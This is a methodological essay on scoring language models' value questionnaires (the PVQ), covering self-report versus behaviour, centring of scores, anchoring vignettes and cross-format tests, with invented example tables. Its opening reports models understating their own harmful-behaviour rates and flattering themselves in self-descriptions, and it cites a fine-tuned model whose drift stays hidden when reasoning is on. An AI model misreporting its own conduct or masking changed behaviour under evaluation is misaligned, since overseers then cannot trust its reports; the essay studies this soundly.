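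This difference could be accurate if the models behaved better than AI agents in general. But the models also understated their own measured rates of harmful behaviour, and their answers about AI in general predicted their behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves. Asking about "you" apparently made the answers more flattering and added little self-knowledge. Both questions are about conduct, so the 15-point difference may not apply to the portraits on the PVQ. The comparison would be easy to repeat there by having the model rate how much each portrait resembles itself, a typical AI assistant and an ideal one. If its answers about itself always matched the ideal assistant, even after fine-tuning had changed its behaviour, the score would mostly reflect the model's knowledge of which answers are considered good.

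Self-descriptions can be checked against behaviour, which so far gives them little support. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-reports and human ratings of their replies. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the relationship between self-descriptions and behaviour is inconsistent and sometimes negative.

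Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can also examine them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked as good as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. But its internal readings had shifted steadily, and its answers shifted too when reasoning was switched off. A questionnaire given only in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change.

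Researchers could also vary the audience, because people disagree about what is desirable. A portrait of someone who values obedience and tradition looks admirable to some readers and narrow-minded to others. If a model rates such portraits high when the researcher describes a devout, traditional community and low when the researcher describes a liberal university, it is adjusting its answers to the audience. Steady ratings would rule out that kind of flattery, but the model could still be applying a single idea of a good answer that it learned in training.

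## Does centring scores on a model's own average remove response style?

In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) quote Schwartz's argument that trade-offs between values influence what people do, so researchers should measure the relative importance of a person's values instead of taking each rating at face value. For example, someone offered a better job far from their elderly parents has to weigh achievement against benevolence. If they rate both values highly, their choice may depend on which one they rate higher.

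Ipsatization expresses each score relative to the respondent's own average. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how using language models affects people's values, points out that someone who rates every item 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every item 3.

This reasoning combines two claims. The first is that a high average reflects how the respondent uses the scale. The second is that the average doesn't matter even if it is real, because choices depend on priorities. A researcher who wants to measure how strongly a model holds its values can't rely on the second claim, so they need evidence for the first before centring.

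### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

Centring takes one subtraction, and full ipsatization adds a division:

centred score = raw score − average of all the respondent's answers

fully ipsatized score = centred score / standard deviation of the respondent's answers

Suppose a response style shifts every answer by c points and stretches the answers by a factor s:

recorded answer = c + s × unbiased answer

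Suppose response style changes each unbiased answer x to c + s × x. The respondent's average is then c + s × the unbiased average, so subtracting it from each answer removes c. The standard deviation is s times the unbiased one, so dividing by it removes s. Acquiescence and a steady preference for high numbers shift the answers, so centring removes them. Extreme responding stretches the answers and midpoint responding squeezes them together, so correcting for either also requires dividing by the standard deviation.

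Here are three invented models on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6. The standard deviations come from the five scores in the table.

| Value | Model X, raw | Model Y, raw | Model Z, raw | X and Y, centred | Z, centred | All three, fully ipsatized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +1.41 |
| Self-direction | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.71 |
| Security | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
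| Tradition | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.71 |
| Power | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.41 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y differ by a full point on every value, but their centred profiles are identical. Z's profile matches theirs only if the researcher also divides by the spread. Dividing is riskier than centring, because the gap between benevolence and power may really be much larger for Z, and dividing removes that difference too.

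Neither step changes the order of the values within a model, because each adjusts all of that model's scores in the same way. Centring therefore can't correct a ranking that response style has distorted. It helps only with comparisons between models, and the centred scores no longer measure the level of a value.

### What centring costs

Model Y might have the same values as X but rate everything higher, or it might hold all five values more strongly. The centred scores are the same in both cases.

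Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used people's centred PVQ scores to adapt a model's advice to each user. If a value was relevant to the question but the user's centred score for it was negative, the prompt could tell the model to give that value low priority. Someone who rates tradition 5 ("like me") but averages 5.2 overall has a centred score of −0.2 for tradition, so the model could treat tradition as unimportant to them even though they hold that value.

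Centring also makes the scores depend on one another. If a model lowers its ratings for two of ten values by two points each, its average falls by 0.4, and its centred scores for the other eight values rise by 0.4. Mayer calls this the "fixed pie" problem.

Lou Hicks described the properties of such scores in a 1970 paper that Mayer and Siegenthaler cite. The best known follows from the fact that the scores always add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. If k values have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r, then:

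kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ² = 0

r = −1 / (k − 1)

After centring, the average correlation between ten values is −0.11 even if the values are unrelated. With Schwartz's four broad groups of values it is −0.33, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that caring about one group means caring less about the others.

Centring doesn't remove ceiling effects either. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave the 40-item PVQ to eight open models, and Qwen3-30B scored the maximum, 6.00, on five of the ten values. Subtracting its average leaves those five values tied. A model that gives the same answer to every item has a centred score of zero on every value, and full ipsatization would require dividing by its standard deviation, which is also zero.

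### The debate over people's scores

Researchers disagree about whether the benefits of centring outweigh these drawbacks. In 2004, Ronald Fischer reviewed the methods for adjusting scores in cross-cultural research. Borg and Bardi report that he called the results "ambiguous", but Mayer cites the same review, along with a 2010 paper by Fischer and Taciano Milfont, as recommending ipsatization for comparing cultures' averages. Jia He and Fons van de Vijver advised against correcting scores for response styles. In their longitudinal study, response styles overlapped with personality and values, so a correction would remove some of both.

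Borg and Bardi compared raw and centred scores in six samples. In the raw scores, most correlations between the ten values were positive. The first principal component, the single combination of values on which people differ most, accounted for 27–46% of the variation and correlated at 0.98 or more with people's average rating. Centring therefore removes the largest difference between people, so it matters whether that difference is only a response style.

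Some researchers argue that a person's average rating is only partly response style. A person with a high average may also be more "value-guided", meaning that values in general play a larger part in their life. In a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life, 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, and only 0.07 with attending religious services.

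A response style could also explain these results. People who readily say that a portrait is like them may also readily say that they feel positive about themselves, and a question about how often someone attends services leaves less room for that tendency. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure well-being without asking people to rate themselves.

The same survey shows how centring can change a conclusion. All ten raw value scores correlated positively with optimism about the future, from 0.02 for security to 0.22 for self-direction. After centring, six of the ten correlations were negative, and the ten added up to about zero. Scores that always sum to zero can't all rise with optimism, so some of the negative correlations had to appear whatever the respondents were like. The negative correlation for tradition means that more optimistic people rated tradition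 as less important relative to their other values, not that traditional people were less optimistic.

Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should centre scores, but call it premature to discard the average routinely. The case for centring seems stronger for models than for people. On personality items keyed in the same direction, Meyer and colleagues attributed most of the difference between models to response bias, but little of the difference between people. If the same is true of value items, which nobody has tested, most of the difference between models' averages is response style.

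### Which average to subtract

A researcher could also subtract an average from other items, to keep a respondent's general attachment to values in the scores. Mayer tried this with the family values of mothers in 17 cultural groups. In one version, Mayer subtracted each mother's average over 137 questionnaire items, including the items on family values. In another, Mayer used only 15 items on unrelated subjects.

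Czech mothers ranked seventh of the 17 groups on the raw scores. They came first by a wide margin after centring on the whole questionnaire, but 13th after centring on the 15 items. Their average over all 137 items was the lowest of any group, while their average over the 15 items was the third highest. The two averages can't both be good measures of how Czech mothers use a rating scale.

Mayer also compared the scores with an independent survey of family values in eight of the cultures. The correlation was 0.94 for the raw scores, 0.63 after centring on the whole questionnaire and 0.94 after centring on the unrelated items. This favours centring on the unrelated items over centring on the whole questionnaire, though eight cultures is a small sample and the other survey's averages may contain the same response styles.

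Centring on the value items is easier to defend with Schwartz's questionnaires than with most others. Their portraits cover opposing motives, so a strong preference for one side of the circle should partly cancel out in the average. Mayer mentions a rule of thumb that ipsatized scores are suitable when there are more than ten traits and their correlations are below 0.30. The PVQ-RR has enough traits, with nineteen values, but the shorter versions have only ten. The average correlation was below 0.30 in five of Borg and Bardi's six samples, but some pairs of values correlated as high as 0.71.

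With models, researchers could easily add portraits that have little to do with values, such as "It is important to him to write in short sentences". A model's average rating of many such portraits would show how readily it claims to resemble anyone. Subtracting that average would lower Y's scores to X's level if Y simply rates every portrait higher, but would leave them higher if Y cares more about the values. The PVQ studies of models described below instead subtract the average of the value items or value scores.

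### How studies of models score the PVQ

Centring scores sometimes makes no difference. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave the 40-item PVQ to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and subtracted each respondent's average answer. They then correlated the models' profiles across the ten values. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlations with the other models averaged 0.70, and all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. Correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

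Raw scores would have given exactly the same correlations, because a correlation already subtracts each profile's average and divides by its spread. A uniform tendency to give high ratings therefore can't explain why the models agree so closely, though a shared idea of what a good answer looks like still could.

Song and colleagues compared the models' PVQ scores with how likely the models were to give certain replies to everyday questions. They used raw scores, but the comparison used only the ranking of the values, which centring doesn't change. They dealt with option order separately, by presenting the scale in both directions and averaging the results. Centring could matter more for another of their tests, which measured how far and in which direction the scores moved when a model played someone else, such as an older or a left-wing person.

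Centring does matter when researchers compare the sizes of scores. X and Y differ by an average of one point before centring and by nothing afterwards. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural alignment, measures such differences between profiles on the 21-item PVQ. It centres each profile on the average of the ten value scores instead of the 21 items. The item average gives universalism extra weight because it has three items and the other values have two. The choice makes little difference for a respondent with 6 on universalism and 4 on everything else, whose value average is 4.20 and item average is 4.29.

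Segerer analysed raw ratings, but the regression estimated an overall level for each model, which partly centres the ratings. ChatGPT's odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.6 times Gemini's across all four groups of values. Centring would remove that difference, and with it the finding that ChatGPT gave the highest ratings in every group. DeepSeek's especially low ratings for power and achievement would remain.

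Centring could also create a new difference between models. Segerer expected DeepSeek to give more weight to benevolence and universalism than the other models did, but found no clear sign of it. DeepSeek's low ratings for power and achievement pull down its average, which would raise its centred scores for everything else. A researcher might then conclude that DeepSeek puts more weight on benevolence and universalism, when it had only rated power and achievement lower.

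Hyland, Newsham and Prince, in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, report raw scores for GPT-4o mini and centre them only for comparison with people. When they had the model play someone who cares little about security, its raw score for personal security was far below that of a neutral persona, but its centred score was above the typical human score. The researchers suggest that the persona may not have fully taken hold, or that people and the model differ in how much they value security. Another possible explanation is that the persona lowered many of the model's other ratings too, since centring removes any drop that all the values share.

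### Do models' values form a circle?

In people, compatible values tend to rise and fall together, which is the main evidence for Schwartz's circle. Rozen and colleagues tested whether the same holds for models by treating each of 300 conversations as one respondent. They calculated the correlation between every pair of the nineteen values, then used multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a map. They rotated and shifted this map to fit the human one as closely as possible and added up the squared distances that remained, so a total of zero would be a perfect match.

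The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.7. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The names prompt added a title and surname, and the value anchor told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

| Model | Basic prompt | Names | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
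| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With the value anchor, every model came close to the human map. When a model played someone devoted to one value, it also rated the neighbouring values on the circle high and the opposite values low. This shows the models have learned which values go together in people. It isn't evidence that a model has such values itself, because the prompt supplied a different value from one conversation to the next.

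The poor match under the basic prompt is also hard to interpret. Correlations need variation between conversations, so if a model gave the same coherent answers every time, no map could be drawn from them. Gemma 2 27B gave identical scores on some values at a temperature of zero, which made the correlations impossible to calculate.

A uniform response style is unlikely to explain the poor match. If a model leaned towards high numbers in some conversations and low numbers in others, all the correlations would rise, but the map depends mainly on which correlations are higher than others. Borg and Bardi found the circle in people's scores, both raw and centred. In all six of their samples, centred scores fitted a perfect circle better, but raw scores fitted better when the values could lie anywhere on the map.

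The average ranking of the values was closer to the human ranking. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

### When the bias differs from item to item

Centring subtracts one number from all of a model's scores, so it removes a bias completely only if the bias is the same on every item. The order of the answer options often has a larger effect on items where the model has no firm view. In this invented example, listing "very much like me" first hardly changes the benevolence score but adds more than a point to the tradition score.

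| Value | Unbiased score | Effect of option order | Recorded score | Error after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +0.1 | 5.6 | −0.3 |
| Self-direction | 4.0 | +0.3 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Tradition | 3.5 | +1.2 | 4.7 | +0.8 |
| Power | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |

The average effect is 0.4 points, so centring takes 0.4 off every score. Tradition is still 0.8 too high and still ranks above self-direction, which the model actually values more. The scores for benevolence and power are further from the truth than before, because centring has spread tradition's error over the other values.

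A similar problem arises when some items count for a value and others count against it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses questions from the World Values Survey to score 106 models on Schwartz's ten values. Each question can count for or against several values, so a preference for high numbers would raise some scores, lower others and cancel out where the questions are balanced. Subtracting the same number from all ten scores could not correct them all.

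Hyland and colleagues' data show how unevenly a change of format can affect the values. They gave GPT-4o mini the PVQ-RR 300 times with each portrait in a separate prompt, and 300 times with the portraits one after another in the same chat. The published scores appear to run from 0 to 5. Centring them gives the last column below.

| Value | Separate prompts | Same chat | Change in raw score | Change in centred score |
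|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of society | 1.71 | 4.28 | +2.57 | +1.85 |
| Tradition | 1.50 | 3.27 | +1.77 | +1.05 |
| Achievement | 2.77 | 3.49 | +0.72 | 0.00 |
| Concern for equality and justice | 4.89 | 5.00 | +0.11 | −0.61 |
| Hedonism | 3.71 | 3.27 | −0.44 | −1.16 |
| Average of all nineteen | 2.92 | 3.64 | +0.72 | 0.00 |

Centring removes the whole change in achievement, which rose by exactly the average amount. But the security of society still climbs from 15th place to joint fifth. Concern for equality was already near the top of the scale and had too little room to rise with the other values, so centring turns its tiny increase into a clear fall. Across all nineteen values, centring reduces the typical change only from 0.80 to 0.59 points.

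Averaging each portrait's scores over the two directions of the scale before centring corrects for option order. In the invented example, if reversing the list lowered tradition by 1.2 points, the two effects would cancel and leave no error for centring to spread.

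## Could anchoring vignettes put models on a common scale?

Centring can't distinguish a model that holds its values strongly from one that rates everything high. To tell them apart, researchers need every model to rate the same thing outside itself, such as an anchoring vignette, which describes a fictional person. If two models read the same description of a woman and rate her kindness 3 and 5, they must be using the scale differently, unless they understood the description differently. Researchers use these ratings to adjust what respondents report about themselves.

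### Clean water in China and Mexico

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes to deal with survey results that contradict what is known about a country. One of its examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but also report the most illness.

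The researchers surveyed 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 people in three provinces of Mexico. They asked how much say respondents had in getting the government to address the issues they cared about, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then asked the same question about five fictional people who lack clean drinking water. Alison has the most say, because her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win. Moses has the least, because he can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

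Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China. When the researchers compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the five fictional people, the Mexican respondents ranked higher. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had given themselves less say than Moses, one of the five.

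There is no independent measure of how much say people have, so this result is convincing mainly because it agrees with what we know about the two countries. A second comparison, of eyesight in China and Slovakia, could be checked against an eye chart test. Chinese and Slovak respondents reported about the same difficulty recognising someone across a road. But on the chart, the average Chinese respondent saw at 6 metres what someone with normal vision sees at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the average Slovak. The vignettes corrected the survey answers in the right direction, showing worse eyesight in China.

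### Seven positions from three people

The simplest correction records only where a self-rating falls among the same respondent's ratings of the vignettes. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 possible positions, so three vignettes give seven.

For the PVQ, a researcher could show a model the portrait of a man who thinks it important to help others, and ask how much he is like the model. The researcher would then ask how much he is like Ben, who rarely helps anyone, Carla, who helps her friends when they ask, and Dina, who spends most weekends looking after her neighbours. The seven positions are:

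1. below Ben
2. equal to Ben
3. between Ben and Carla
4. equal to Carla
5. between Carla and Dina
6. equal to Dina
7. above Dina

Here are invented ratings from two models on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6.

| Model | Ben | Carla | Dina | Itself | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Model B gives itself the higher rating, but it rates itself the same as Carla, while model A rates itself above her. Measuring both models relative to Carla therefore reverses their order.

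The reversal depends entirely on B's rating of Carla. B's ratings of Ben, Dina and itself are each one point higher than A's, which an upward bias would explain. If B had rated Carla 4 instead of 5, both models would be in position 5. Since one point on one vignette can decide a comparison, it would be wise to ask about each vignette many times.

King and colleagues also describe a simplified version for two vignettes and continuous ratings:

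corrected score = (self-rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Anchoring vignettes, like full ipsatization, remove a response style that shifts or stretches all the ratings. But they keep the overall level of a model's values, which ipsatization discards, because a model that really values everything more will place itself higher among the fictional people.

However, vignettes can't correct the ranking of values within a model. A model at position 5 on helping and position 4 on tradition doesn't necessarily value helping more, because the positions depend on how helpful and how traditional the researcher made the fictional people.

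### Ties and misordered vignettes

If a respondent gives two vignettes the same rating or puts them in an unexpected order, the self-rating can fit several positions. *What to do about Biases in Survey Research* (King, 2013) lists the possibilities for two vignettes, and the same rules give these results for three.

| Ben | Carla | Dina | Itself | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
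| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 to 6 |

The tie in the first row doesn't affect the model's position, because the model rates itself above both Ben and Carla. In the second row, the model rates itself equal to both. In the third, it rates itself below Ben, which is position 1, but also between Carla and Dina, which is position 5.

The last row shows a model that always answers 6. Its raw score would suggest a strong commitment to helping others, but the range from 2 to 6 shows that its answers contain almost no information. Some of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested answered this way.

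Short scales produce more ties. On a four-point scale, there are only four ways to rate three people in strictly increasing order.

### Shifting thresholds

Recoding the answers into positions loses information through ties, and every respondent has to rate the vignettes. King and colleagues therefore also developed a statistical model, now known as CHOPIT (compound hierarchical ordered probit). It assumes that each respondent perceives a level on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide this scale into the available answers:

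perceived level = actual level + noise

answer = k if the perceived level is between threshold k − 1 and threshold k

The thresholds can differ between respondents. King and colleagues give the example of a country where people die young and "elderly" might begin at 40. A 45-year-old would be called elderly there but middle-aged in the United States.

Self-ratings alone can't show whether a group has a higher level or lower thresholds. The vignettes help distinguish the two because Moses has the same amount of say no matter who rates him. If one group gives him higher answers, the statistical model estimates lower thresholds for that group and applies them to its self-ratings.

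China came out 0.67 standard deviations above Mexico when the model used the same thresholds for everyone, but 0.36 below when thresholds could vary between respondents. The threshold between "no say" and "little say" was 1.06 standard deviations lower in China, so Chinese respondents needed much less influence to choose "little say" over "no say". The model did not constrain the order of the five fictional people, and its estimates put them in the order the researchers had intended.

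A researcher could use CHOPIT on language models by giving each model its own thresholds and treating its repeated runs as respondents. This would work badly for a model that gives the same answer every time, because CHOPIT needs some variation in the answers to estimate how far a level is from a threshold. Without that variation, the data show only which two thresholds the level lies between.

### How the assumptions fared with people

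Both corrections rely on two assumptions. Response consistency means respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the fictional people. Vignette equivalence means all respondents perceive the same level of the trait in a vignette, apart from random error. King and colleagues saw the second assumption fail when they considered describing a healthy person as able to run 20 kilometres. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy.

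*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tests both assumptions in eight African and Asian countries and compares older people's ratings of their mobility and cognition with objective measures. Both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mostly in Africa, and failed within others, mostly in Asia.

The most relevant study for questionnaires about character is *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012). People in poorer countries with shorter life expectancies tend to rate themselves as more conscientious. The study tested whether this happens because people judge themselves by local standards, which is called the reference-group effect. In the study, 2,965 students rated themselves and 30 fictional people on six aspects of conscientiousness.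 One of the fictional people, Alex, usually works at least 12 hours a day and hasn't had a holiday for five years.

The students largely agreed about the fictional people. The typical rank correlation between two samples' average ratings was 0.93. Differences between samples explained about 4% of the variation in vignette ratings, compared with 9% for self-ratings. Correcting the self-ratings changed the order of the samples only moderately, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 between the original and corrected rankings. Samples typically moved about two places, though Estonia rose ten places on dutifulness. Corrected conscientiousness scores were still negatively related to wealth and life expectancy.

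This is fairly good evidence that different standards don't explain the puzzle. But Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge that some of their descriptions were abstract, and it is hard to apply a local standard of punctuality to someone described only in general terms. There were also many ties and misorderings. With three vignettes for each aspect, 65% to 92% of students had a single corrected position, and the rest had a range.

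*The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used the same ratings, but its correction for response style did change the ranking of the samples. It used all 30 vignettes to measure how often each student chose the ends or the middle of the scale, then corrected the self-ratings for these preferences. Because everyone rated the same people, a preference for extreme answers couldn't come from having more extreme people to rate. Comparing self-ratings with the vignettes should also remove a preference for extreme answers, so it isn't clear why the two corrections had different effects, though thirty ratings may measure a person's style better than three.

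A person's ratings of the same vignettes can change over time. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, 93 people rated descriptions of health-related quality of life twice. Most group averages hardly changed, but the agreement between individuals' first and second ratings was only about 0.2 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect. A correction based on one rating of each vignette could add a lot of noise to an individual's score.

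### When a correction improves random answers

Vignettes seemed to solve another puzzle in PISA, an international study of 15-year-old students. Within a country, students with more positive attitudes to learning tend to do better on the tests, but countries whose students report more positive attitudes tend to do worse. Patrick Kyllonen and Jonas Bertling used vignettes from the 2012 study to examine whether differences in how students use the scale could explain this reversal.

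*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives the wording of three vignettes. One teacher sets mathematics homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. Another sets it once a week and always returns the answers in time, and a third sets it once a week and never returns them in time. Students rated on a four-point scale whether each teacher was concerned about students' learning. When researchers used the vignettes to correct students' answers about their own teachers and attitudes, the correlations between countries changed from negative to positive.

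*A Note on Construct Validity of the Anchoring Method in PISA 2012* reports that a single vignette out of three may have produced this apparently successful reversal, much as Carla did in the example above. The corrected answers also grouped into different underlying dimensions from the original ones, although both came from the same students.

von Davier, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Vignette Scoring on Reliability and Validity of Self-Reports*, found a more general problem. Recoding answers with vignettes raises Cronbach's alpha and the correlations between corrected variables whether or not the assumptions hold. It does so even when the original answers are random and unrelated.

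A simplified correction that subtracts a vignette rating from every answer shows how this can happen:

corrected answer 1 = answer 1 − vignette rating

corrected answer 2 = answer 2 − vignette rating

If the two answers and the vignette rating are independent and have the same variance, σ², each corrected answer has a variance of 2σ². The corrected answers share the vignette rating, which gives them a covariance of σ², so their correlation is σ²/2σ² = 0.5. Ten random answers corrected with the same rating would have an alpha of 0.91, which would normally suggest an excellent scale.

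So better alphas and stronger correlations after correction are poor evidence that vignettes have worked. The eye chart is much better evidence because it doesn't use the rating scale.

In *Anchoring vignette*, Chen (2022) compared the method with forced choice in three samples from China and the United States. Vignettes worked better when they described the specific trait being measured, and worse when vignette equivalence failed. Overall, they corrected less bias than forced choice, but they may still be useful for measuring trait levels because forced choice has trouble showing that a respondent is high on every trait.

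### Would a model judge itself by the same rule?

Using anchoring vignettes to correct a language model's value scores is only a proposal, since no one appears to have tried it. The "value anchor" in Rozen and colleagues' prompts is a different technique that tells the model which value to hold. The most similar existing method, from Vera Pichardo, converts a model's written answer into a rating by measuring how similar the text is to a reference statement for each point on the scale. Reference statements that described behaviour in everyday language worked much better than formal survey phrases, which may also be true of vignettes. But because a similarity measure assigns the rating, the method doesn't show how the model uses a scale.

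Response consistency is the more doubtful assumption for models, partly because some are reluctant to claim inner experiences. A model might rate Ben, Carla and Dina sensibly, then answer 1 for itself because it considers an AI to have no values. The correction would put the model in position 1, less helpful than Ben, and so count its disclaimer as a lack of kindness.

Socially desirable responding causes the opposite error. It may inflate Model A's rating of itself, as it did for the models in Blandfort and Pawar's study, but it shouldn't affect the model's rating of Dina. If the self-rating rises from 4 to 5, Model A moves from position 5 to position 6, and the vignettes can't reveal the error.

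Even the effect of option order might not cancel out, because a model may be less sure whether it is helpful than whether Dina is. If listing "very much like" first adds 0.2 points to the vignette ratings and 1.2 points to the self-rating, subtracting one from the other leaves an error of 1 point.

Vignette equivalence may be easier to satisfy, because many models are trained on similar text and may interpret a short description in much the same way. But one model might interpret Carla's waiting until friends ask as respect for their independence, and another as a lack of concern.

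Published vignettes may also be in models' training data. The documentation for *mexchn*, a data set for the statistics program R, is on the open web and includes the vignettes from the China and Mexico survey. A model that recognises these vignettes could reproduce their published order without showing how it normally uses the scale.

### An experiment

Researchers could test much of this without knowing a model's true values. They would ask one model to rate itself and the vignettes in several formats, reversing the scale and labeling it with numbers or letters. The model's values are presumably the same each time, so its position relative to the vignettes should stay the same even if its raw ratings change. These invented results show what success and failure would look like.

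| Format | Ben | Carla | Dina | Itself | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Reversed, all ratings rise | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Reversed, only the self-rating rises | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In the second row, the vignettes remove the effect of the format. In the third, response consistency fails and the error remains. A model that gave itself a flattering answer in every format would still pass, so the researchers would also need to test whether it judges itself by a different rule than it uses for the vignettes.

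To do that, they could write a neutral account of how the model behaved in a set of real conversations, including some in which it was unhelpful. One version of the prompt would attribute the behavior to "another AI assistant" and the other to "you". The facts are identical, so a higher rating for "you" would suggest self-flattery, and a lower one modesty or reluctance to claim values. This compares the standards the model applies to itself and to another assistant given the same evidence, but it doesn't show what the model relies on when it rates itself without such an account.

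To test vignette equivalence, the researchers could ask each model which of two fictional people is more helpful, presenting every pair in both orders. If models rank the people differently, those vignettes shouldn't be used to compare them. The researchers could also compare published vignettes with new ones that describe similar levels of helpfulness. If a model ranks the published ones almost perfectly but often misranks the new ones, it has probably seen the published ones.

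Finally, they could pair each model's self-ratings with a different model's vignette ratings and calculate alpha again. If alpha is just as high with another model's ratings, the correction is producing the consistency, as von Davier and colleagues warned.

Three vignettes per value seem a reasonable start, because Mõttus and colleagues found that a third vignette added considerable information but a fourth and fifth added little. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* uses four for a five-point scale, so that one falls between each pair of neighbouring answers. The same rule would require five for the six-point PVQ.

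Three vignettes for each of the PVQ-RR's nineteen values would require 57 new descriptions of fictional people. The model would answer four questions about each portrait, one about itself and three about the fictional people. Asking every question in both directions of the scale, with 25 repetitions, would take 57 × 4 × 2 × 25 = 11,400 prompts per model, compared with 2,850 without vignettes.

A quicker option would be to ask the model which fictional person it most resembles. King and colleagues tried this with people and found that it worked less well, partly because respondents had difficulty remembering and assessing all the descriptions at once. This may be less of a problem for models. The question also needs no rating scale, but researchers would have to vary the order of the descriptions.

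## What stays the same when the format changes?

A tendency to pick high numbers can raise a rating, but it can't affect a choice between two written replies, because that choice involves no numbers. If a model rates the kinder reply higher and also chooses it over the other one, that tendency can't be the whole explanation. Researchers can test whether a value is more than response style by also measuring it in formats where that style can't affect the answer.

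For a group of models, the reasoning looks like this:

score in format 1 = value + style 1

score in format 2 = value + style 2

If the styles are unrelated to each other and to the value, and vary equally in both formats, the correlation between the two sets of scores is the value's share of the variance:

correlation = variance of value / (variance of value + variance of style)

If values and styles vary equally, the correlation is 0.5. If style makes up 81–90% of the variance, as Meyer and colleagues estimated for personality items keyed in one direction, the correlation is 0.10 to 0.19.

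Agreement between formats rules out only the distortions that the formats don't share. Socially desirable responding, for example, could favor the kinder reply in both formats. Comparing formats is also a weaker test of the ranking of values within one model, because a uniform pull towards high numbers doesn't change that ranking.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, gave 35 configurations of open-weight models 5,144 situations from four existing collections. A configuration is a model with fixed settings, and 15 of the 35 were base models. The situations ranged from everyday dilemmas to decisions about AI, and each came with two or five replies written in advance. The models did three tasks:

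- **Rating:** The model read one reply and chose one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Choice:** The model chose between two replies. The researchers counterbalanced the order.
- **Free answer:** The model saw only the situation and wrote what should be done and why.

The tasks can give quite different results. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network. A different reply won every comparison in the choice task, and when GLM-4.7 answered freely, it recommended a divorce attorney.

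To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair of replies a score of 1 if the model chose the reply it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. Ten configurations met all the criteria for a reliable result, and their median score was 0.73 (chance is 0.5). The best, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 0.86.

Ties make these scores hard to interpret. A model that rates most replies "like me" produces many ties, and each tie pulls the score towards 0.5. A score of 0.73 could mean that the model had no ties and followed its ratings 73% of the time, or that 54% of the pairs were tied and the model followed its ratings on all the others. So a response style could lower the score of a model whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

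In all 17 configurations with usable data, ratings predicted choices better than chance in each of the four collections. Ten counted as successes, and the other seven fell short because they produced too few valid answers in at least one collection.

The researchers also compared each configuration's ranking of Schwartz's ten values across the tasks.

| Comparison | Configurations | Median rank correlation | Range |
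|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
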